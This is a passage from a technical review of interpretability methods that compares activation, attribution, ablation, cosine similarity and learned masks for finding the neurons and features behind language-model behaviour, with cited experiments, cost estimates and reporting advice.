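They ranked GPT-2's attention heads by this score and measured how well the ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient method on the intact model. A gradient version that also compared the two states reached 0.938, so gradients were not the main obstacle. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method requires knowing the primary set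 in advance.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that many apparent backups already work against the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal simply removes the reason for their opposition. They call these units counterweights. Their experiments asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed the dose to these core neurons and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the answer. They found a roughly straight line:

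contribution of r at dose λ = own contribution + γλ

A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. A counterweight has a negative γ at all doses between −1 and 1, so it becomes steadily more helpful as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive slope, and the other 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

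This is good evidence against a sudden switch for most of these units, but the researchers had selected units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, so some heads may still be true backups. Gong and colleagues' results fit either account, because their score measures the size of an effect and would also grow for a unit that goes from weak opposition to strong support. Under either account, ablating the earlier unit has a smaller effect than the unit's contribution to the intact model.

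### Scoring a whole ranking

If units interact, a good ranking should produce sets that work together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tests this on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. A method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replaces everything else with values from a matched input. It computes the faithfulness of the resulting circuit at each size, as in the subject–verb agreement tests.

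The benchmark computes two scores from these results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a constant line at 1, so lower is better. Circuits that strongly favour the right answer score well on CPR, while those that behave like the full model score well on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying components with a strong harmful effect, since including them lowers faithfulness.

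Exact patching of one connection at a time can give a worse ranking than attribution patching, which only estimates the same effects. On IOI in a small Qwen model, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.15 for attribution patching and 0.72 for a random ranking. In GPT-2 small, exact patching had the best CMD, 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the poor result in Qwen. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

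### Learning which units to keep

Learned masks test many units together during training. A mask gives each unit a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its activation and 0 replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to preserve a behaviour while keeping as few units as possible. Earlier methods needed a separate penalty to make the mask small, and researchers had to tune the penalty's strength and train a new mask for each circuit size.

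Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, learns a single ranking for all sizes. Every unit starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of units to keep, and a random pair of matched inputs.
2. Turn each score s into a mask value α = σ(s + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and c is the constant that makes all the mask values add up to k.
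3. Run the model on the first input, replacing each unit's activation with α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the second input.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the first input's answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

Suppose the small network's neurons have reached scores of 0 for A, −2 for B and 2 for C. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.25 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.71 for C. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the values are 0.75, 0.29 and 0.96. Every value rises with the budget, so the larger circuit always contains the smaller one. The researchers partially replace units only during training; in the final test, they keep the k highest-scoring units and replace the others completely.

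The ranking of connections that Arora and colleagues submitted to the benchmark had an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test data, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose it.

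Arora and colleagues themselves warn about two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can offset poor results at others. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, since half the area comes from circuits that contain 50% to 100% of the model. A random ranking gains about 0.25 in that range alone, because faithfulness rises to 1 when the circuit includes the whole model.

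They therefore propose another measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the correct answer and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in size. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every kind of unit they tested, including single neurons and SAE features, but for some kinds it did slightly worse than integrated gradients on compactness. Choosing small budgets more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR.

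Adding redundant units to a mask does little to preserve behaviour, so training may leave them out. In the network capped at 2, A or C alone preserves the output, so a mask limited to one unit could select either equally well. In the "an" group, neurons 11888 and 3846 alone bring the KL divergence down to 0.07, almost the same as with all six. A mask could select only these two and give the other four low scores, even though those four can take over when the first two are missing. To find them, a researcher would have to remove the selected units and search again.

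## Experiments that compare activation with attribution

Ablation shows which units the output depends on, so researchers can also use it to judge which ranking finds those units best. In the most direct comparison of this kind, Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B with eight scores and formed groups from the neurons each score selected. They then counted how many prompts the groups could explain under the necessity and sufficiency tests from the previous section. Groups based on gradients explained roughly two to four times as many prompts as groups based on activation alone.

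### From single prompts to recurring groups

Their method, neuron community discovery, looks for groups of neurons that matter on many of the same prompts. For each prompt, it scores every MLP neuron at the last token and lists the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. It then links two neurons if they are listed together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Suppose one neuron is listed on 1% of a million prompts and another on 2%. If they were unrelated, they would be listed together on about 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 14. The researchers require a z-score of at least 8, which here means about 313 prompts. Without the correction for individual frequencies, a neuron that ranks high on almost every prompt would be linked to almost every other neuron.

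The Leiden clustering algorithm then divides the linked neurons into groups, or communities. A resolution setting controls the communities' size. No single setting suits every behaviour, so the researchers pool the results of several. A community explains a new prompt if it passes the causal tests in at least one layer.

In the full experiment, on ten million prompts from web text, Wikipedia and mathematical writing, communities of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of new prompts. Requiring the same community to pass in at least four layers lowered this to 8.7%, and requiring twelve lowered it to 3.3%. Most of the communities' behaviours are simple. A language model sorted the communities by function and classed 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "make up". It classed only 2.9% as handling grammar, but these accounted for 15.3% of the explained prompts. The unexplained prompts may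 also have small groups of neurons behind them that the ranking or the clustering missed.

### Eight scores on the same prompts

To compare scores, Shilov and colleagues repeated the discovery process on one million prompts, changing only the score that selects the top five neurons per layer. They measured coverage on the same 852,263 prompts each time. The table gives the share of prompts that the best 10,000 communities explain. All the scores ignore signs.

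| Score | Target of the gradient | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | Log probability of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | Same | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient | Log probability of the word that really came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient | Gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | Log probability of the model's top prediction | 6.31% |
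| Activation × length of output weights | None | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | None | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | None | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities (control) | Same as the first row | 2.91% |

The gradient contributes more than the activation, but the product of the two works best. A neuron with a large gradient may barely activate on a prompt, in which case removing it changes little. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports an SAE feature in a vision model that ranked second by an attribution score that includes activation, but 146th by gradient sensitivity alone.

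The most likely reason activation did so badly is that all three activation scores leave out how later layers use the neuron's output. Differences in scale between neurons don't explain the gap, because standardising the activations lowered coverage slightly and weighting them by output length added only 0.02 percentage points.

Raw activation also worked slightly better than standardised activation when multiplied by the gradient. This result may depend on the test, since zero ablation removes a neuron's whole activation. If the tests had replaced each neuron's activation with its average, a score based on the distance from the average might have done better.

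For the shuffled control, Shilov and colleagues took the communities from the first row and swapped neurons between them within each layer. This kept each community's size and layers, and the number of times each neuron appeared. The control therefore still consists of neurons that activation × gradient selected, and it tests whether their grouping matters. Even with their groups intact, the activation-based communities explained slightly fewer prompts than the scrambled ones. A scrambled community can still pass if one neuron is enough in one layer, which probably accounts for much of the 2.91%. Ten scrambled communities explained less than 0.2% of prompts.

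The tests favored attribution, so its better result is unsurprising. They measure how setting neurons to zero affects the next token, and activation × gradient estimates that effect. The size of the gap is useful to know because many researchers select neurons by activation and then ablate them. But the result doesn't count against using activation to find what a neuron detects, since a neuron that fires reliably on French text detects French whether or not the next token depends on that neuron.

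The experiment also covers only one model and only groups of neurons, and none of its eight scores is a cosine similarity. It uses only the last token, so it misses neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign.

### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against neurons already found by a different method. In an earlier 2026 study, which shares at least two authors with theirs, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that help it add numbers. The model reuses many of them for questions about hours, months and weekdays. To find these neurons, the researchers first tested interventions on directions in the layer's activation space to learn which ones the model uses for the calculation. They then selected the neurons whose output weights align with those directions.

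For each kind of question, Shilov and colleagues averaged activation × gradient over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18:

| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would include an average of 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons. The score clearly identifies the right part of the layer without any intervention.

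The list always has 40 places, so a smaller set of known neurons is easier to recover in full. The rising percentages therefore don't show that the score works better for weekdays than for addition. Known neurons made up 43% of the list for addition, 50% for hours, 33% for months and 35% for weekdays. The other neurons on each list could be mistakes, or they could matter even though their output weights don't line up with the learned directions. The check doesn't include a ranking by activation, so it supports gradient scores but doesn't show that they work better than anything else.

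### Choosing a unit's examples by relevance

Researchers usually describe a unit starting from the images that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, proposed selecting images by attribution instead, using those on which the unit contributes most to the prediction. They call this relevance maximisation.

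They measure the contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older relative of RelP. LRP starts with the score for a class and shares it out backwards through the network. If a unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and input i supplied zᵢⱼ of the unit's total input zⱼ, then i receives

(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Each input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit, by setting the relevance of the other units in that layer to zero before continuing backwards.

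In the small network, LRP divides the output of 15 on x = (3, 4) into 1.56 for the first input coordinate and 13.44 for the second, so the first seems to matter very little. CRP for neuron A divides its relevance of 2 into 1.2 for the first coordinate and 0.8 for the second. A relies mostly on the first coordinate, but the combined scores don't show this because neuron C contributes much more.

A unit can activate strongly on an image and still have little relevance, because later neurons combine it with other units. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − b) from two units. On one image, a is 10 and b is 12, so the later neuron outputs zero and neither unit receives relevance through it. On another image, a is 4 and b is 1, so the later neuron outputs 3. If its relevance is also 3, a receives 4 and b receives −1. Ranking by activation would make the first image the better example for a,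 although a contributes nothing to the later neuron's output on that image.

Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.111 between average activation and average relevance across the positions of one channel in a ResNet image classifier. For a single strongly active position, the correlation across images was 0.547. These two examples come from one layer and don't establish a typical value.

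Their case studies show that a channel's label can change when it is based on relevance instead of activation. One channel in the image classifier VGG-16 responds to cars and coarse patterns. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are types of vehicle, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance are alligators, limousines and crocodiles, so the model mainly uses the channel's response to patterns to recognise scaly skin. On the most relevant image, an alligator, the channel ranks second in its layer and supplies 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the most activating image, an ambulance, it ranks 27th and supplies 0.8%.

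In another version of VGG-16, the images that most activate channel 361 show spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that it detects thin white lines. The most relevant images mostly show written characters. These led the researchers to discover that training photographs in several classes, including safes, whistles and can openers, carry similar watermarks, which the model had learned to use as evidence for the class. The thin-line interpretation still holds, since letters are made of thin lines and the model uses the channel for whiskers when it recognises a puma, but the top activating images would not have revealed the watermarks.

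The clearest case is in the first layer of a network that classifies birds, where the result can be checked against the weights. Two channels respond most strongly to green, but relevance selects yellow images for one of them. According to its weights, that channel responds to green and is inhibited by blue, so it also fires for yellow, which contains green and red but no blue. The other channel is inhibited by red, so yellow suppresses it.

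Relevance can also distinguish units that look redundant when judged by activation. Four channels in a later layer all respond to buttons and keys. On pictures of remote controls, the two that prefer round buttons count in favour of the class "remote control", while one that prefers keyboard layouts counts against it. On pictures of laptops, the signs of their relevance are nearly reversed. Merging the channels because they activate together would lose this distinction, which the model uses.

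These differences are common but hard to measure. In VGG-16, the sets of example images chosen by activation and by relevance overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets. Low overlap doesn't always mean that the sets show different concepts. Thousands of images may contain the red stripes that an early channel detects, so two methods can choose different images of the same thing. Relevance-based examples depended less on the pooling rule than activation-based ones. For one channel, choosing images by maximum activation gave dogs' legs, while summing activation over the image, or using relevance with either rule, gave scenes of the sea.

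A user study is weaker evidence for choosing examples by relevance rather than activation. Participants had to decide whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With CRP maps and relevance-based examples, they were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% when it hadn't. With the next best method, Grad-CAM heatmaps, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. But none of the alternatives included activation-based examples, so the advantage may come from showing people examples at all.

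This work was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and its case studies use older image classifiers rather than language models. The researchers recommend looking at both sets of examples, which seems right because the activation examples show what makes the unit fire and the attribution examples show when the model relies on it.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

Work on language models from 2025 makes a similar division, but it usually measures the effect of turning a feature up rather than its contribution to a particular prediction. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for describing a feature:

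- the texts that activate it most;
- the tokens that its output direction promotes or suppresses when multiplied by the model's output weights;
- the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers raise the feature's activation on 32 random prompts.

In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a description. The sample included SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama.

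The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average peak activation. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and did the same for two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

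Descriptions generally did best on the test that matched their source. On the input test for Llama's neurons, descriptions based on activating texts passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for projected tokens and 74% for changed logits. On the output test for features in Gemma's residual stream, the order reversed, with 49.2% for activating texts, 56.5% for projected tokens and 54.9% for changed logits. Descriptions that combined the sources usually did better on both tests than those based on any single source. The input test is lenient, because a description that is too broad can still pass if a few of the sentences happen to activate the feature.

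The texts that activate a feature and its effect on the model's output can together suggest a meaning that neither shows alone. For example, one feature fires on texts about business and competition, and turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the descriptions covered complementary aspects, in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13% they had no clear relation. All these descriptions had passed both tests, so the figures probably understate how often a feature's inputs and effects disagree.

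Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma's SAEs appear "dead", meaning no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and built prompts from their output tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. About three-quarters of the successful cases needed only a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, so activating a feature this way doesn't show that the model uses it in practice.

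### Choosing features to steer a model

Steering, which changes what a model writes by raising a unit's activation, is another way to test whether activation identifies the units that affect the output. The output score of Arad and colleagues, introduced at the start, predicts which SAE features will work for steering. Computing the score takes one forward pass per feature, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

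They steered with each feature on 50 openings and counted how many words from its list of promoted tokens appeared in each continuation. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. It rose by about 0.4 when they dropped features with an output score below 0.01, and reached 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only those above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Features in late layers have higher output scores, but depth alone doesn't explain the gain, because selection also helped within those layers.

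This test is partly circular because it counts tokens from the same list that the output score uses. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, avoids the problem by having a language model judge whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

| Steering method in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
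| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published result. Compared with their own run without selection, the selected features score 1.9 times as high in layer 20 and 1.2 times as high in layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unselected features did better than the published ones. Selection also drops the concepts whose features score badly, so the new average covers an easier set. Selection does improve the scores, but by less than the reported two- to threefold, and prompting the model still works much better.

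### Where cosine similarity fits in

Few comparisons include cosine similarity as well as activation and attribution. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses all three to look for the SAE features behind a chat model's refusals. It selects features by their cosine similarity to a refusal direction, by the difference in their activation between harmful and harmless requests, and by attribution patching. Its own method restricts attribution patching to features near the refusal direction, because attribution patching alone favours effects on a single token.

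Other studies cover only part of the comparison. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranks features by activation and then measures their cosine similarity with a probe direction. On a sentiment task in Gemma 2 2B, the features closest to the probe direction were consistently near the top of the activation rankings, but several features with low activation rankings were also close to it.

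*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranks SAE features by their alignment with a refusal direction and by how differently they respond to refusals and wrong answers. One feature fires on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, and three others separate refusals from wrong answers better. Yet the paper identifies the first feature as the one that writes the opening word of a refusal and carries the causal effect. The causal test covered only this feature, so it can't show which ranking is best overall.

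No published experiment seems to test all three measures on the same task for individual neurons. Shilov and colleagues' comparison would be a natural one to extend, by also ranking neurons by the cosine between their input weights and the normalised residual stream. Cosine similarity would probably do about as badly there as activation, because it also ignores everything that happens after the neuron. A fairer test would include a second criterion, such as how well each measure identifies the inputs that contain a known concept.

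## Costs, and an order in which to use the measures

One run of Llama-3.1-8B gives the activation of every neuron, but ablating each neuron separately on the same prompt takes 458,752 runs. It therefore makes sense to apply the measures that need little compute to all neurons and ablate only a short list.

### Counting passes

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. A forward pass already computes all 458,752 activations, so recording them adds little work. Cosines with the neurons' input weights also take little extra computation, because the gate and up sums are already dot products, and dividing each one by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine. A concept direction needs one extra dot product per token, which adds 4,096 multiplications to the roughly eight billion the model already performs.

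A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the weights stay fixed. It needs more memory, though, because the software must keep intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. The gate and up sums alone take 1.8 MB per token.

The memory figures in the table assume two bytes per number and leave out the model's weights, which need about 16 GB.

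| Method | Passes for one prompt | Extra memory | Target needed? | Labels or second input needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak activation | 1 forward | 0.92 MB for the scores | No | No |
| Cosine with input weights | 1 forward | Scores and the lengths of the weight vectors | No | No |
| Cosine with a concept direction | 1 forward | 8 KB per direction | No | Examples to build the direction |
| Correlation with a concept | 1 forward for each input in the dataset | A few running sums per neuron | No | Labels |
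| Activation × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | At least 1.8 MB per token | Yes | No |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same, plus the second input's activations | Yes | Second input |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | Same as activation × gradient | Yes | Not with a zero baseline |
| Ablating every neuron singly | 458,752 forward | 0.92 MB for the scores | Yes, or a measure of change such as KL divergence | Not with a zero baseline |
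| Ablating every subset of 12 neurons | 4,096 forward | One result per subset | Same as above | Not with a zero baseline |

At 20 passes per second, activation × gradient takes a tenth of a second and ablating every neuron takes 6.4 hours. Reusing results from earlier layers roughly halves the ablation time, since ablating a neuron in layer 20 doesn't change the layers before it. But testing interactions between neurons quickly becomes unmanageable. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components would need 2ⁿ forward passes.

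Learned masks require training for each task rather than for each prompt. Arora and colleagues trained each mask for 5,000 steps in their experiments on single neurons and SAE features. Older methods that train a separate mask for each circuit size take about 50 times as much compute as theirs.

### Storing activations

At two bytes each, the activations for one token take up 0.92 MB, so the activations for a million tokens take up 0.92 TB. Choi and colleagues described Llama's neurons using a dataset that includes 10 billion tokens of web text, and storing all the activations for that text would take about 9,200 TB.

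Researchers avoid this by keeping a running top-k list for each neuron, with a fixed number of places, say 100. After each excerpt, they compare the neuron's peak with the lowest value on its list. If the peak is higher, they replace that entry with the new peak and the excerpt's ID. They then discard the excerpt's activations.

An example command in Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the code behind those descriptions, processes a million excerpts of 95 tokens each and keeps up to 100 excerpts per list. Storing every activation for that text would take 87 TB. The lists for all neurons take 275 MB, with two bytes for each peak and four for each excerpt number, or 550 MB if positive and negative peaks have separate lists. Transluce's published lists are larger, at 427 GB, presumably because they also contain the text and its activations.

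Building the lists took about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU hours. Scoring the descriptions written from them took 2,891 GPU hours. In a project of this kind, recording the activations takes a small part of the total compute.

Running sums also give other statistics, such as a neuron's mean and standard deviation, which need a count, a sum and a sum of squares. Correlation with a concept also needs a count of the labels and, for each neuron, a sum of activation times label. For 1,000 concepts, these per-neuron sums take about 1.8 GB at four bytes each.

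A top-k list keeps nothing from the rest of the neuron's range, so a researcher who later wants examples of moderate activation has to run the whole dataset again. To prevent this, they can divide the range into ten bands and keep a random sample of 20 excerpts from each. Once a band is full, the nth excerpt to fall in it replaces a randomly chosen one of the 20 with probability 20/n, which gives every excerpt in the band the same chance of being in the final sample.

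### From a question to a tested set of neurons

The researcher's question comes first, because it determines which of the measures that need little compute is useful. To find out what a neuron detects, a researcher can collect its activations on a dataset and correlate them with concept labels. To check whether a text contains a known pattern, they can use the text's cosine similarity with the pattern's direction, or its projection onto that direction if strength matters.

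Activation × gradient is the right screening measure for finding which neurons produced an answer. Filtering by activation first would save almost no compute, because one backward pass already covers every neuron. It could also remove the neurons that matter. In the eight-score comparison, groups based on activation explained only about a quarter as many prompts as groups based on activation × gradient.

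Ranking the neurons again with another baseline is a useful check before trusting the resulting list. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for neurons involved in a syntactic task. A baseline of zero and a baseline taken from the activation on a contrasting input gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same. The paper also uses integrated gradients to check that the highest-ranked neurons aren't there because of errors in the linear estimate. If the two baselines give different rankings, the researcher has to decide which baseline fits the research question.

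The next step is to intervene on the leading candidates and measure their actual effects. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of why language models prefer certain numbers when any number in a range would do, used attribution to pick 20 candidate neurons in Qwen3-4B. It then selected the one whose intervention most increased the probability of 17. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, intervened on the 300 neurons with the highest estimated effects and kept 12: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Keeping the second six makes it possible to detect neurons that are weak alone but have an effect in combination.

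Testing sets of neurons is practical once the list is short. For 12 neurons, all 4,096 subsets and the 300 single interventions together need less than 1% of the passes needed to ablate every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. For larger collections, researchers can also use attribution to choose which prompts to test. Shilov and colleagues tested a group of neurons on a prompt only if at least one member was among the highest-scoring neurons in its layer on that prompt.

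Finally, the researcher should fix the set of neurons and test it on new inputs. Yamamoto and colleagues selected their culture neurons with questions about food, work and sport, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. This is a harder test than holding back random questions from the same categories. A test is weaker if the researcher has already seen the result. *When Every Choice Is Correct* acknowledges that exploratory ablations had identified its leading neuron before the selection rule was final.

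The controls should be random neurons from the same layers that are about as active as the selected ones. Suppose the selected neurons have activations near 5 and a typical neuron's is near 0.05. Setting a typical neuron to zero then removes only a hundredth as much activation, so it would probably have little effect even if the selected neurons had no special role. Yavuz's controls for one experiment therefore include highly active neurons with low attribution scores.

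Several random draws are better than one. The probability that the selected set would have a larger effect than each of 99 random sets by chance is 1 in 100. With the ten draws that Yamamoto and colleagues used, it is 1 in 11, although the size of the difference is also evidence.

### Two sets of twelve neurons

Yavuz's results show why random controls are not enough. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the other option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions reduced the lead by 24%.

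These neurons added almost the same signal for every capital question. Their typical activation was 2.53, and they typically differed from their averages by only 0.12. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions barely changed the answers. The model needed this signal, but there was no evidence that it identified a particular capital.

The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model must first identify the country as France. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer ("France") more likely than the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

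The full 12 were rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Reporting "the 12 neurons responsible" would therefore suggest a more definite result than the experiment supports.

The sets still worked when Yavuz rephrased the question but had a much weaker effect on other questions. Activations from unrelated two-step questions also substantially reduced the correct answer's lead, so part of the original effect came from disrupting the answer rather than from supplying "France".

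### The neuron that promotes "an" in GPT-2

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) went through many of these steps at a 48-hour hackathon. They wanted to know how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has written the word that follows. Given a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gives "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes "a" the top prediction.

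They ran the model on the lemon text and restored activations from the apple text, one layer at a time. If d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the share recovered is

recovery = (d after patching − d on lemon) / (d on apple − d on lemon)

The MLP blocks in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 is important for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they patched the neurons in layer 31 separately. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference and the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing overall.

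Searching by layer first saved a lot of computation. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons, so patching every neuron would have taken 184,320 passes instead of 5,120. The shortcut can miss a neuron if others in its layer cancel its effect. A layer with one neuron that recovers 50% and another that loses 50% would look unimportant.

Miller and Neo then took the dot product, which they call congruence, of the neuron's output weights with the vector the model uses to compute each token's logit. Neuron 892 had a much higher congruence with "an" than any other neuron did, and the tokens it was most congruent with were "an" and variants such as "An".

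A reader asked why they hadn't used cosine similarity. Neo replied that the dot product determines the neuron's effect on the logits. If two neurons have output vectors in the same direction as the vector for "an", both have a cosine similarity of 1 with it, even if one output vector is ten times as long as the other. At the same activation, the neuron with the longer vector adds ten times as much to the logit for "an".

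The reader objected that the length of an output vector can be somewhat arbitrary, because smaller input weights can compensate for larger output weights, as they did for neuron A in the small network. Neo agreed and suggested also considering the size of the input weights. The reader noted that such rescaling isn't exact in GPT-2, whose nonlinearity is a smooth curve, and that training penalises large weights, which discourages very uneven splits between input and output weights.

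The dot product measures how much a neuron adds per unit of activation. Direct logit attribution multiplies this by the neuron's activation on a particular input to measure how much the neuron added to that prediction, which largely resolves the disagreement for that input.

To test the neuron more widely, Miller and Neo ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They grouped the tokens by the neuron's activation and computed how often "an" was the model's top prediction in each group. The share rose with activation, with some noise, until it reached 100%. They didn't publish a correlation coefficient.

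This result concerns the model's predictions, not the words that came next. "An" occurred 12,000 times in the data but was the top prediction only 1,500 times. Readers can also easily confuse a neuron that fires before a word with one that fires on it. Commenting on Miller and Neo's hackathon entry, Neel Nanda pointed out that their phrase "encoding for an" suggested a neuron that fires on "an".

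A high dot product doesn't always lead to such a clear relationship. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 stood out for its match with "though", but its activation tracked the model's prediction of that token much less closely, partly because the neuron also promotes "however". Miller and Neo then looked for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. In the five most distinctive pairs, the neuron's activation strongly predicted the token.

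The published results support different conclusions about neuron 892 when taken separately:

| Measure | Conclusion from this measure alone | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The neuron fires most strongly before "an" | Whether it causes the prediction, and where it would rank on the apple text |
| Match between the stream and the input weights | The match starts to grow around layer 16, with no single earlier layer responsible | How the neuron's cosine compares with those of other neurons |
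| Dot product of output weights with "an" | The neuron can promote "an" more per unit of activation than any other | Whether it does so on a given prompt |
| Cosine of output weights with "an" | None, because the post gives no cosines | Whether the neuron would still rank first |
| Gradient-based attribution | None, because the post gives no gradient scores | Whether it would have found the neuron without patching |
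| Patching | Restoring the neuron recovers half of the preference for "an" on one pair of texts | Whether it has the same effect elsewhere |

Neo made the last point himself and gave it as the reason for also examining the neuron's output weights and its activations on other text. The post doesn't report removing the neuron from the apple run, so it isn't clear whether the model's output depends on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of six neurons does a similar job, and removing any one of them has little effect. The next steps for GPT-2 would be to remove neuron 892 on new sentences, both alone and together with other neurons that promote "an", and to compare the results with those from removing equally active neurons in the same layers.

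### What to report

Yavuz's study responds to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". According to Yavuz, Goodfire's write-up doesn't explain how it chose the size of the group or what intervention it used to remove the neurons. The second omission is important because the effect of the 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital experiment was 27% with one replacement value and about zero with another. Readers need at least the following details to interpret or repeat a result:

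| Detail | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording point | The layer, the place within the MLP block and the tokens covered | *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* records the gate after its nonlinearity, at prompt tokens only |
| Pooling | How token values become one score, and whether signs count | Yamamoto and colleagues take the highest signed attribution over all tokens |
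| Normalisation | The formula and the reference inputs, or that the scores are raw | Wilam computes z-scores from the same neuron's activations at similar positions |
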